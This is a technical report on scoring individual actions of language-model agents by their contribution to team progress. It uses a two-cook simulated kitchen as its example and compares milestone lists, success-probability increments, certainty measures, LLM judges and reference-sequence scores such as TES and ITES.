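# Scoring individual agent actions by their marginal contribution to team progress

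## What it means to credit a single action in a team

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision contributed to an outcome. It arises wherever feedback comes late and covers many decisions at once. A checkers player, for example, knows who won but not which moves won the game. The problem is harder in a team because the outcome depends on many decisions by several agents (programs or people that choose actions). Developers who train teams of language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, face it when they decide which behaviour to reinforce, and anyone who runs such a team faces it when looking for the steps that wasted time or did damage.

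### A kitchen with two cooks

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a kitchen in which two language-model agents, Alice and Bob, prepare a dish to order. Alice's side has the ingredients, clean dishes, a chopping board and a blender. Bob's side has a pot, an oven and the delivery point. Neither agent can reach the other's equipment, and they share only a counter. Only Bob has the recipe, so Bob has to tell Alice what to fetch and cut.

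The benchmark contains 30 dishes at six levels of difficulty. Baked pumpkin soup, at the third level, has a four-step recipe: slice a pumpkin, bake the slices for three timesteps, cook them in the pot for three more, then fill a dish and deliver it. Sun and colleagues list the sixteen actions that complete it with no waste.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick up a pumpkin | pick up the slices from the counter |
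| 2 | put it on the chopping board | put them in the oven |
| 3 | cut it | bake |
| 4 | pick up the slices | pick up the baked slices |
| 5 | place them on the counter | put them in the pot |
| 6 | pick up a clean dish | cook |
| 7 | place it on the counter | pick up the dish from the counter |
| 8 | | fill it with soup |
| 9 | | deliver |

Actions in the same row do not necessarily happen at the same time. Bob cannot start until Alice has finished the fifth action, but Alice can fetch the dish while the oven is running. The task succeeds if Bob delivers the right dish within the time limit, which is one and a half times the shortest possible time. If he delivers a wrong dish, it disappears and the task usually fails.

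Sun and colleagues used the kitchen to test models, but suppose a developer trained them there and gave the team a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In one run, Alice fetches a second pumpkin that nobody needs and then stands idle for two timesteps, but Bob still delivers in time. Cutting the pumpkin, fetching the spare one, and standing idle all receive a reward of 1. In another run, Alice slices well but the team fails because Bob forgets the pot, so her slicing receives 0.

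GRPO, a common method for training language models, also gives every action in a run the same credit. It runs a task several times and scores each run by its reward minus the group's average. If four runs out of ten end in soup, the average is 0.4, so every action in a successful run gets +0.6 and every action in a failed run gets −0.4. Given enough runs, the pluses and minuses cancel for idling that is equally common in good and bad runs, so the scores are right on average. But they are noisy, and the noise gets worse as tasks get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) argues that crediting whole runs works tolerably for a single chain of reasoning and poorly for agents that take dozens of turns with tools. Zhang reports one symptom, the "echo trap", in which agents trained this way drift into repeating the same tool call.

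### The terms, in the kitchen

An *action* is one command that an agent issues, such as cutting whatever lies on the chopping board. The *history* is the ordered record of what has happened so far. Sun and colleagues keep a separate history for each cook, containing only that cook's actions. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) also includes the agent's observations and rewards in the history. A *policy* is the rule that turns what an agent sees into its next action or probabilities over possible actions. Bob's policy is a language model plus its written instructions, and it may react differently to the same kitchen at different times.

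A *reward* is a number that an agent receives as feedback, and a *shared reward* is one number that goes to the whole team. The *return* from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then until the end, usually with a discount on later ones:

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at time $k$, $T$ is the last timestep, and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With no discount ($\gamma = 1$) and a single reward of 1 at delivery, the return is 1 from every timestep of a successful run, so it distinguishes actions no better than the shared reward did. A discount gives actions different scores, but based on how close they are to delivery rather than how much they contributed. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an idle timestep just before delivery scores 0.9, while an action ten timesteps before delivery scores about 0.35, even if it was a cut the soup could not have been made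 without.

*Utility* is the value of the final outcome, which the team is trying to maximise. In the kitchen, the team wants to make the right soup on time. A *progress measure* is a number, computed from the state or history of the task, that tracks how far the team has got. A crude one counts finished recipe steps, from 0 to 4. The *increment* of an action is the measure after it minus the measure before it. When Alice cuts the pumpkin, the count goes from 0 to 1, so the cut has an increment of 1.

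Crediting actions is difficult even in this small example. Picking up the pumpkin has an increment of 0, although a cook must do it before the pumpkin can be sliced. Baking takes three timesteps, so the count rises well after Bob has started the oven, perhaps while he is doing nothing. A finer measure would fix some of these problems. Measuring progress is still useful because it can often distinguish between actions when utility can't. In Sun and colleagues' tests at the pumpkin soup level, GPT-3.5 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B both failed every run, so a reward for success would have treated all their actions alike. But GPT-3.5 scored 36 out of 100 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 9 on how closely the cooks' actions followed a known good sequence.

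A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if one thing had been different. To construct one for Alice fetching the clean dish, we can restore the kitchen to the moment just before she fetches it, make her wait instead, and let both cooks carry on. The team loses nothing if Alice fetches the dish one timestep later, while the soup is still in the pot, but the task fails if she never fetches it, because Bob has nothing to serve the soup in. The *marginal contribution* of fetching the dish is the difference in team progress between the original run and the counterfactual one, so it depends on what replaces the action and on how the cooks behave afterwards.

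Increments and marginal contributions are easy to confuse because both are differences. An increment is the change in progress since an earlier moment of the same run, while a marginal contribution compares the run with a different one that usually never took place. Either can be larger. Fetching the dish finishes no recipe step, so its increment is 0, yet the soup may depend on it. Cutting the pumpkin has an increment of 1, but if Alice would have cut it a moment later anyway, with time to spare, the action doesn't change the final outcome.

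### Which agent, which moment, which action

Both cooks were indispensable to the pumpkin soup, since there would be no ingredients without Alice and no oven without Bob. But knowing this doesn't help identify an unnecessary action, such as getting the spare pumpkin.

Sun and colleagues describe two runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 in which Bob made the same mistake, asking Alice to cut a vegetable without first asking for it to be put on the chopping board. In the first run, Alice noticed the missing action and added it, and the cutting went ahead. In the second, she copied the request as it stood and the kitchen rejected it. A score based on results would therefore penalize Bob only in the second run, even though his request was equally faulty in both and the difference came from Alice's response.

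A separate question is which moment decided the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate how an action can be correct without making a difference, using a small decision problem in which the agent's first choice settles the outcome. After a good first choice, every later action is optimal because the agent still gets the full reward, but none contributes anything because any alternative would have done as well. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* that success does not mean the last round of a discussion deserves the credit, since an earlier round may have decided the outcome.

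The system credits roles and rounds separately. Several agents with fixed roles, such as planner and critic, talk for several rounds, and after each round another module merges what they wrote into a shared summary. Language-model judges score every role in every round. A role's credit is its average score over all rounds, and a round's credit is the quality of its summary. Separating the two makes sense because they lead to different repairs. A role with low credit gets new instructions, while low credit for a round leads to new instructions for the merging module.

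But totals per agent and per timestep, even together, don't identify which individual actions were useful. A run can be laid out as a grid with a row for each agent and a column for each timestep, so that each cell is one action. If Alice does something useful at the first timestep and Bob at the second, each agent and each timestep has a total of one useful action. The totals are the same if Bob is useful first and Alice second, even though the useful actions are in different cells.

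It is also not always obvious what should count as a cell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a separate survey by the same author, lists eight units that can carry credit, from the whole team down to the individual token, the word-fragment that a language model produces at each step. Messages are one of the eight. In Zhang's example, a critic's remark that a plan will not work can turn a run of 1,500 steps from failure to success, but uniform credit gives it the same weight as routine chatter. Bob's requests are messages of this kind. Alice has no recipe, so when she picks up the right vegetable, Bob's request for it deserves part of the credit.

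### Two lines of work that meet here

Pignatelli and colleagues trace research on credit over time to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. The question became central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves through trial and reward. Most methods estimate the future reward from a given point and measure how an action changes that estimate. RUDDER, a method from 2019, trains a model to predict the final return from a partial run and credits each step with the change in that prediction, which is an increment in the sense used above.

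The other line of work began with systems of many simple agents, such as soccer-playing robots, foraging robots and network traffic routing. Researchers had to judge one agent when the only available score described the whole system. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, a 2004 conference paper by Agogino and Tumer, explains that giving every agent the system's score works badly in large systems because the other agents' actions obscure the effect of its own. The paper describes a remedy, now known as a difference reward, that compares the system with and without the agent. A related measure from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, averages such comparisons over every order in which the contributors could join.

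Agogino and Tumer also showed that the two lines can coincide. They treated a single agent moving through a series of states as a team, with a separate decision-maker at each state. To remove a decision-maker, they ended the run at its state, so the run earned nothing more. The team's total with that decision-maker minus the total without it is then the sum of all rewards from that state onward, which is the return.

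This result stops being useful in the kitchen example. If removing an action means halting the run, then removing any action before delivery prevents the team from delivering the soup, so every action scores 1 again, including the idle timesteps. Halting is the wrong alternative to compare against, because if Alice had not fetched the spare pumpkin, the cooks would have carried on and still delivered the soup.

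According to *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), many single-agent methods may scale poorly to teams because the number of joint observations and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Alice has six kinds of action and Bob has eight, which makes 48 combinations in one timestep and more than 110,000 sequences over three, even without distinguishing which vegetable each action involves.

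Few credit assignment methods for language models deal with teams so far. Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* covers the literature from January 2024 to 31 July 2026 and includes 56 core methods, which directly change how credit for an outcome is divided among actions. Of these, 21 deal with reasoning by one model, 31 with agents that act over many turns or with a mixture of the two, and four with teams. Three of the team methods, M-GRPO, SHARP and Dr. MAS, mainly separate or rescale credit between agents. Only MAPPA takes the individual action as its main unit, and its scores come from an AI evaluator's judgement of each action.

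Zhang made the selection, and the count is slightly low because it omits C3, which Zhang lists separately as a method for both single agents and teams. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how C3 replaces one message in a team's exchange and then continues the run to its final reward, which makes it a real counterfactual for a single action. Of the 84 entries in Zhang's survey of agent teams, 23 attach their signal to agents and two attach it to messages, and C3 is the only one that estimates what would have happened had a message been different.

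## Choosing a measure of progress

To measure how much an action changed the team's progress, developers first have to decide what counts as progress. If they count finished recipe steps, Alice's trip for the clean dish has an increment of 0. If they estimate the probability that the soup arrives on time, the same trip could have a large increment or none, depending on what the cooks would do next. Developers have mostly used four kinds of measure: milestone lists, the estimated probability of success, agreement among teammates or with the truth, and the judgement of a language model that reads the record. The next section covers a fifth, comparison with a reference sequence.

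### Milestone lists

A milestone is a subgoal that a person or program can check, such as having sliced the pumpkin. The obvious measure is the share of milestones that the team has reached. *AgentBoard* (2024), a benchmark that tests language-model agents in nine text environments, turns this share into a *progress rate* by keeping the highest value so far:

$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k)$$

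Here $K$ is the number of milestones, $s_i$ is the state at time $i$, and $f(s_i, g_k)$ is 1 if that state satisfies milestone $g_k$ and 0 otherwise. If the milestones are the four steps of the soup recipe, each adds 0.25.

The wording of the milestones affects the measure. If the first milestone is "there are pumpkin slices in the kitchen", it stops being true when the slices become soup, so the share of milestones reached falls even though the team is closer to finishing. "A cook has sliced the pumpkin" stays true, but checking it requires the history as well as the current state.

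Keeping the maximum is sensible for rating a whole run but awkward for scoring one action, because the increments can never be negative. Suppose Bob delivers the wrong dish, and both the dish and the soup in it disappear. The progress rate doesn't change, so the action that ruined the run gets an increment of 0, the same as a harmless pause. A developer who wants to find damaging actions should drop the maximum and use the plain share, with milestones that lapse when the work behind them is lost. However, a team can then earn a positive increment for regaining a milestone it lost, a problem covered later under reward shaping.

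The progress rate describes the task and not who moved it forward. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, a set of cooperative and competitive tasks for teams of language models, add names. They record which agents contributed to each milestone. If agent $j$ contributed to $n_j$ of $M$ milestones, its score is

$$\mathrm{KPI}_j = \frac{n_j}{M}$$

and the team's score is the average over agents. In the soup run, Alice slices, and Bob bakes, cooks and delivers, so Alice has 1/4, Bob has 3/4 and the team has 1/2, although the soup is finished. If the record also credits Alice with the delivery because she brought the dish, she has 2/4 and the team's average rises to 5/8. Nothing about the soup has changed. The average goes up whenever more agents have a hand in each milestone, so it partly measures how widely the work was shared.

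The main drawback of milestones is the work of writing them, since every new task needs its own list and some way of checking it. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) makes checking easier by writing each subgoal as a short grading note and having a language model decide whether the run satisfied it. The notes can cover tool calls, replies to a user and states, whereas a program would need a separate checker for each. However, the model's mistakes become errors in the measure. The paper also reports the best progress over several attempts at a task. This number shows what an agent can achieve at its best, but it isn't useful for assigning credit to actions, because the wasted steps are likely to be in the attempts it leaves out.

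The main problem with milestones is that the action that completes one gets all the credit. Only four of the sixteen actions in the soup list complete a recipe step: the cut, the bake, the cooking and the delivery. The other twelve are all necessary, but each has an increment of 0, the same as standing idle. A longer list helps, but a list with a milestone for every necessary action is close to a reference sequence. Equal weights are also unrealistic, since most teams may fail in the last quarter of the recipe.

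### The estimated probability of success

A developer can avoid writing a list of subgoals by measuring progress as the team's probability of success from its current state. Each action is scored by how much it raises that probability, so subgoals are weighted automatically. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) develops this measure for a single language model solving mathematics problems line by line, and its definitions carry over to teams.

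Let $\mu$ be the policy that takes over from some point and finishes the task. Then $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the probability of success from state $s$, and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is the probability if somebody first takes action $a$ and $\mu$ does the rest. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

If each action has only one possible result, $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ equals the value of the next state. The advantage is then the probability after the action minus the probability before it, which is an increment as defined in this report.

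Earlier work rewarded each step with $Q$ itself rather than the change in $Q$. Setlur and colleagues illustrate the problem with two partial solutions, one more promising than the other. The model's next line lowers the chance of success by 0.05 in the more promising solution and raises it by 0.20 in the other. A search that keeps the line with the highest $Q$ keeps the one that lowered the chance of success, because that line started from a better position.

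Setlur and colleagues call $\mu$ the *prover* and argue that it should differ from the model in training. One reason is that a standard training method already computes the model's own advantages from the final reward, so adding them again changes nothing. Another is that the increments are only informative if the prover has the right level of ability. If it almost always fails or almost always succeeds, wherever it starts from, its probability of success barely changes. When they trained models on the success probabilities of strong provers, the models learned to write only rephrasings of the question, since the prover could still solve the problem however many they wrote.

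The effect is easy to calculate for one family of provers. A best-of-$K$ prover makes $K$ attempts and succeeds if any of them is right, so its probability of success is $1 - (1 - Q)^K$, where $Q$ is the probability for one attempt. Take an action that raises the single-attempt probability from 0.1 to 0.3:

| Attempts | Before the action | After the action | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
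| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For the smallest model, four attempts gave the best search results, ahead of two and 32. The 27-billion-parameter model gained more with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself in that role. On this analysis, a useful prover distinguishes between the actions the learner takes and does not rank them in the opposite order from the learner.

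Searching with a model trained to predict these increments was over 8% more accurate than generating whole solutions and picking the one a verifier rated highest. Adding the increments to the reward during training made learning five to six times more sample-efficient. Both results are for mathematics, where the final answer is easy to check and only one agent acts.

*AgentPRM* (2025) extends the approach to agents that take many actions in an environment. It calls the probability of success after an action its *promise*, and trains a model $\mathcal{M}$ to predict it by minimising the squared error against estimates $\hat{Q}$ from sampled runs:

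$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{M}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

*AgentPRM* uses the word "progress" differently from Setlur and colleagues, to mean the dependence between successive steps. It adds this measure because promise rates each action separately, while the actions in agent tasks make sense only together, as when Alice puts the slices on the counter and Bob picks them up.

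Training a predictor is worthwhile because direct estimates require many trial runs. To score all sixteen soup actions, a developer needs an estimate at seventeen moments, counting the start. Running 20 trials from each moment takes 340 runs, but an estimated probability near one half still has a standard error of about 0.11. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.16, which is too large to reliably detect an action that raises the probability by 0.1. Running 400 trials from each moment reduces the standard error of a difference to about 0.035, but requires 6,800 runs for a single pot of soup.

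### Whose future play

The probability of success depends on how we assume the agents will act for the rest of the task. The most natural assumption is that they will all act perfectly, but this has an odd consequence.

Take a deterministic task, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, and suppose that the only reward comes at the end. Write $V^*(s)$ for the best outcome that the team can still reach from $s$, and $s_a$ for the state after action $a$. A perfect team picks the action that leads to the best next state, so

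$$V^*(s) = \max_b V^*(s_b)$$

and the increment of any action $a$ is

$$V^*(s_a) - V^*(s) = V^*(s_a) - \max_b V^*(s_b) \le 0.$$

When progress is measured by the value under perfect play, the best action has an increment of exactly 0, meaning it did no harm, and every mistake has a negative increment. No action can score above 0, because the value before the action is calculated assuming the best action will be taken. A developer who kept only the actions with positive increments would therefore discard every step of the recipe.

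In the kitchen, $V^*$ is 1 as long as the cooks could still deliver on time. All sixteen useful actions score 0, and so does each idle timestep that fits within the slack in the time limit. The next idle timestep makes delivery on time impossible and scores −1, even though the earlier ones were just as wasteful. Measuring the outcome by delivery time instead assigns blame correctly, because each action that delays the earliest possible delivery by one timestep scores −1, whenever it happens.

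Real teams make mistakes, so increments can be positive when the measure assumes a realistic policy. Suppose Bob forgets the pot in half of all runs, and a reminder from Alice raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. The reminder is worth +0.4 with the real Bob, but 0 with a perfect Bob, who would have remembered anyway. Both values are correct. A developer can learn from the first that the message helped this team, and from the second that a better team would not have needed it.

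If the measure uses the team's own policy, a positive score means that an action is better than what the agent usually does at that point. This is because $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ over the actions the agent might take, weighted by how often it takes each one, so the advantages average to zero under the same weights. If Alice fetches the dish at this point in every run, fetching it scores 0, however much the soup depends on it. The measure also hardly distinguishes useful actions from useless ones if the team almost never succeeds. For example, GPT-3.5 never completed a dish at the pumpkin soup level, so if it played out the rest, the probability of success would probably stay near zero until the last few actions.

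In a task with chance events, the before-and-after difference from a single run can also be positive because of luck. A lucky die roll raises the probability of success, whichever agent rolled it. The advantage avoids this problem by averaging over the possible results of the action.

The assumption can also be hidden in a prompt. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has a language model compare pairs of states from one agent's point of view, trains a scoring function on its rankings, and credits the agent with the change in score. The prompt tells the language model to assume that the teammates act optimally. This keeps Bob's mistakes from lowering Alice's score, but it also gives her little credit for covering for a weak partner.

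### Agreement, and agreement on the truth

The first two kinds of measure need either a list of subgoals or a way to recognise success. In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) tried to do without both. Their Intended Cooperation Value uses only the agents' policies, and credits an action for making teammates more certain about what to do next.

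In the introductory example, two players must both reach a star, and a locked cell blocks the second player's short path. When the first player steps on a key, the lock opens and the second player's policy shifts strongly towards the newly open path. The first player has not obviously moved closer to the star, but the action helped. If the key had opened irrelevant doors instead, the second player would have had more options but no better chance of reaching the star, so counting options would have been the wrong measure.

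The certainty of a teammate $j$ with a set of possible actions $\mathcal{A}^j$ is

$$\log|\mathcal{A}^j| - H(\pi^j)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The certainty is 0 if all actions are equally likely and highest if the teammate is sure to take one of them. All the agents choose their actions at the same time, so to separate their effects the method applies the actions one by one in a random order. After each, it recomputes the policies of the agents whose actions are still to come and credits the agent that has just acted with the change in their certainty. An agent's final value is the average over many orders and timesteps.

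This measure can reward steps that a milestone list misses. Say Bob's policy gives equal probability to eight possible actions, so his certainty is 0 bits. Alice puts the slices on the counter, and Bob's policy then gives 90% probability to picking them up, with the rest spread evenly over the other seven actions. His certainty rises to 2.25 bits, and Alice gets credit for the increase even though her action finishes no recipe step.

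But an agent can be certain without being right or having a good plan. If Alice wrongly told Bob that the soup was ready, he might become just as certain about filling a dish from an empty pot. Selmonaj and colleagues compared certainty with value, a trained estimate of future reward, in three games. In a foraging game, where all the agents must surround the same apple and load it together, certainty and value mostly rose together over 500 episodes. An agent that stepped next to an apple showed the others where to go. In a game of tag, approaching predators made the prey more certain because fleeing was its only option, but they did not improve its expected reward. In simulated football, certainty and value were only loosely related.

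A companion measure, *consensus*, puts one agent in another's position and checks whether their policies would make similar choices. It suits agents with interchangeable roles, but it would mean little for Alice and Bob, who cannot reach each other's equipment.

The method needs no reward, but it does need each agent's probabilities over actions, which a language model behind a text-only interface does not provide. The number of possible orders also grows so fast with team size that Selmonaj and colleagues sample them.

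When the task is to find something out, a better measure is how much belief the team places on the true answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) simulated four searchers looking for a target on a grid of 2,500 cells. Each searcher $i$ keeps a probability $b_i(c)$ for every cell $c$. If the target is in cell $c^*$, the team's *alignment to truth* is the average of $b_i(c^*)$ over the searchers. The paper measures disagreement separately, as the average distance between the searchers' beliefs.

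The searchers followed one of four rules for sending messages. The results below are for the version of the task in which two of the four searchers must reach the target. The last column gives the share of failed episodes in which the searchers still held nearly the same beliefs.

| What the searchers sent | Success | Alignment to truth | Failures with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4% | 0.303 | not applicable |
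| Best guess, every timestep | 38.8% | 0.345 | 96.3% |
| Five likeliest cells, every timestep | 63.9% | 0.633 | 99.0% |
| Five likeliest cells, only after their uncertainty had changed a lot | 73.4% | 0.700 | 6.2% |

Teams that talked constantly almost always failed with their members in agreement. One searcher became confident about a wrong cell, which gave its messages extra weight. The others moved towards its view, grew more confident, and sent the same view back. In failed episodes under every rule, the average belief in the true cell stayed below 0.001, close to where it started. A measure of agreement would have given those messages positive increments until the team failed, while a measure of alignment to truth would have given them roughly none.

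Alignment to truth has its own weakness, which is that it gives little credit for ruling out cells. If a searcher checks five cells and rules them out completely, belief in the true cell rises from 1/2,500 to 1/2,495, or by less than one millionth. Finding the target then raises it to nearly 1, so the last look gets almost all the credit, even though the earlier elimination made it possible. The measure also requires knowing the right answer, so it works on benchmarks and in reviews of finished cases but not during a real search. Finally, it needs explicit beliefs, which the simulated searchers had by design. A developer would have to ask a language model for its beliefs and trust the reply.

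### A language model's judgement

The last option is to show the record to a language model and ask it how much each action contributed. This takes the least preparation, which explains much of its appeal.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to teams with a method called LLM-MCA. The prompt describes the environment and its rules, the data format, the judge's role, and some typical teamwork failures, such as two agents attempting a job that takes three. The judge then reads the agents' observations and actions with the team's rewards, and returns a number for each agent at each timestep, plus an explanation. It can process whole batches of finished runs, which saves time and lets it assess early actions in light of later ones.

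With the small open model Gemma-7B as judge, teams trained on these numbers averaged 0.93 out of 1 on foraging tasks, against 0.85 for the best of three conventional methods. On robotic warehouse tasks they averaged 13.3 against 1.8. Part of the lead may come from the judge's prompt, which includes the rules of the game, while the conventional methods have to discover them. The comparison also measures only how well the trained teams performed, not whether the judge was right about any particular action. Nagpal and colleagues name slowness as the main limitation, along with the price of commercial models.

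One way to reduce computation is to use the language model only once. Zhang describes QLLM, a method in which a language model is given the task description and some example runs and writes a Python function that calculates each agent's credit. The function needs little computation and anyone can inspect it, but a wrong assumption in it about the task affects every score.

The question put to the judge matters a great deal. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three *decision models*, which answer with a choice or a probability instead of text, and compared them with three general language models. Most of the detailed results are for JEV, a commercial decision model. The tasks were all single-agent and came from ALFWorld, a text-based household in which an agent does chores such as putting a heated mug in a cabinet, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

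The judges scored one action at a time, from 0 to 1. They saw either the history up to the action or the whole episode, with any explicit report of success removed. They answered one of two questions. For the success question, they estimated the probability that the agent would complete the task if it took this action and then carried on as usual. For the contribution question, they judged whether the action had made a useful contribution to the goal, guided by the statement that "Later success does not make an unnecessary detour useful."

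To check the scores, Liu and colleagues sorted the actions in 462 ALFWorld episodes by their effect. Some completed a subgoal (a milestone), some changed nothing (a no-op), and the rest fell in between. With the whole episode in view, JEV's average scores were:

| Question | Milestone | Other | No-op |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| Did the action help? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 |

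Within a single episode, the score gap between milestones and no-ops was 0.05 for the success question and 0.36 for the contribution question. All six judges showed a wider gap with the contribution question. The success question separates them less because a judge that has seen how the episode ends can give the same answer for every action in it. The scores then repeat the outcome reward, the signal the developer was trying to improve on.

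Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each action they took the usual GRPO credit and added half the difference between that action's score and the average score in its group of runs. The trained models' success rates were:

| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards alone | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| History so far, success question | 79.0% | 67.7% |
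| History so far, contribution question | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole episode, success question | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole episode, contribution question | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The combination that performed best as a judge also gave the best training results. Training also raised the success rate of a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, by 6.2 percentage points to 83.8% on ALFWorld and by 7.5 points to 73.6% on WebShop. JEV completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions, so a judge need not be good at the task. The queries cost $22 to $30 per training run.

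The ALFWorld figures vary by about three percentage points between evaluations of the same trained model, and the outcome-only figures come from an earlier paper. The gain from 72.8% to 82.9% is much larger than that variation, but the drop to 69.3% is not. On WebShop, the same signal comfortably beat outcome rewards, so the success question is a weaker choice but has not been shown to be harmful. Liu and colleagues also used the success scores themselves rather than the change in score from one action to the next, which Setlur and colleagues recommend. The experiment therefore does not show how well success increments would have done if scored from the history alone.

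In one episode, JEV scored actions more accurately when it could see the ending, but it still overrated a mistake. The agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the cold mug in first, then took it out, heated it and put it back. From the history alone, JEV gave the premature placement 0.79 and opening the microwave only 0.20. With the whole episode in view, the premature placement fell to 0.60 and opening the microwave rose to 0.76. The premature placement still scored higher than walking to the microwave, a necessary step that JEV gave 0.50. A second look around the room, immediately after an identical first one, scored about 0.23 with or without the ending, because a judge can recognize a plain repetition from the history.

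Such scores are better for training than for identifying a particular wasted step. For each episode, Liu and colleagues took as many of the lowest-scored actions as there were no-ops, and counted the no-ops missing from that set. Even the best of the six judges on this test missed 51% of them. Someone inspecting a single run can't average over such errors the way training can across thousands of runs. With two cooks, the judge must also decide whether Alice or Bob deserves the credit for something that took both of them, which neither ALFWorld nor WebShop tests.

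### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide what the scores are for. Training can use noisy scores if they are right on average. Finding a fault in a single run needs scores that are right for that run, which favours checks by a program over estimates and opinions.

2. Write down what the record contains. Without saved states, nobody can rerun the task from the middle to estimate the probability of success. Certainty needs the agents' action probabilities, and alignment to truth needs the answer.

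3. If a program can check the subgoals, start with milestones, and use the plain share so that lost work counts against the action that lost it. Look at how many necessary actions score 0. If most of them do, lengthen the list or add a second measure.

4. If milestones are too coarse and reruns are affordable, estimate the probability of success. State which policy plays out the rest, for every agent, and what an increment of 0 means under that policy. If nearly all the increments are close to 0, try a stronger or weaker policy before concluding that the actions made no difference.

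5. If neither is practical, use a language model as judge. Let it read the finished episode and ask whether the action helped.

6. Test the measure on a few recorded runs before relying on it. Include some actions whose worth is already clear, such as fetching the only clean dish, fetching a spare pumpkin, and standing idle. Liu and colleagues could pick out the best question and context this way for a small fraction of the cost of a training run. If the measure scores the dish and the spare pumpkin alike, choose another one.

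## Scoring an action against a reference sequence

A developer can credit the necessary actions between milestones by listing every action in order and checking how far down the list each cook has got. Such a list is a *reference sequence*, an order of actions known to complete the task. Sun and colleagues wrote reference sequences by hand for all 30 dishes in Collab-Overcooked, with separate lists for Alice and Bob, and called them Referential Action Trajectories.

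The lists yield two scores. The Trajectory Efficiency Score (TES) rates everything one cook has done so far. The Incremental Trajectory Efficiency Score (ITES) is the increment in TES when the cook does something more, with TES as the progress measure. Both can be computed from just the list and a log of the cook's actions, without rerunning the task, training a predictor or consulting a judge.

### How TES and ITES work

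Take one cook and one reference sequence. Let $m$ be the number of actions in the reference and $n$ the number of actions the cook has taken. Let $D$ be the number of reference actions, counted from the top of the list, that the cook has carried out in order. The cook may do other things in between, but may not skip a reference action. Then

$$\mathrm{TES} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,D}{m+\beta^2 n}$$

where $\beta$ sets how heavily extra actions count. Sun and colleagues use $\beta = 0.95$. If a task has several reference sequences, TES is the highest value that any of them gives. It is 0 until the cook completes the first action on a list, and 1 if the cook has done exactly what a list prescribes and nothing else.

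For a history $h$ and new actions $a$,

$$\mathrm{ITES}(a, h) = \mathrm{TES}(h \text{ followed by } a) - \mathrm{TES}(h)$$

The new part can be one action or several. ITES involves no counterfactual, so it does not measure an action's marginal contribution, although Sun and colleagues say it measures the action's "marginal utility."

A small rearrangement makes TES easier to reason about. Dividing the top and bottom by $1+\beta^2$ gives

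$$\mathrm{TES} = \frac{D}{L}, \qquad L = (1-w)\,m + w\,n, \qquad w = \frac{\beta^2}{1+\beta^2} \approx 0.474$$

So $L$ is a weighted average of the lengths of the reference and the history. Every action adds 0.474 to $L$, but only an action that matches the next item in the reference adds 1 to $D$. Setting $\beta = 1$ would weight the two lengths equally, and using 0.95 instead penalizes extra actions slightly less.

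### The tofu example

Sun and colleagues illustrate TES with a five-step reference for Alice: pick up tofu, put it on the chopping board, cut it, pick up the chopped tofu, and place it on the counter. She gets the first three steps right, but then picks up an egg and places that on the counter.

| Alice's action | $D$ | $n$ | TES | ITES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up tofu | 1 | 1 | 0.322 | +0.322 |
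| put it on the chopping board | 2 | 2 | 0.559 | +0.237 |
| cut it | 3 | 3 | 0.741 | +0.181 |
| pick up an egg | 3 | 4 | 0.663 | −0.078 |
| place it on the counter | 3 | 5 | 0.600 | −0.063 |

They compare this with ROUGE-L, which researchers use to compare a machine-written summary with a human one. ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest list of items that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed in either. Alice's history and the reference share four such items: picking up the tofu, putting it on the board, cutting it, and placing something on the counter. The command for the last action does not name the object, so placing an egg matches placing tofu. Since both sequences have five actions, ROUGE-L is 4/5, or 0.8.

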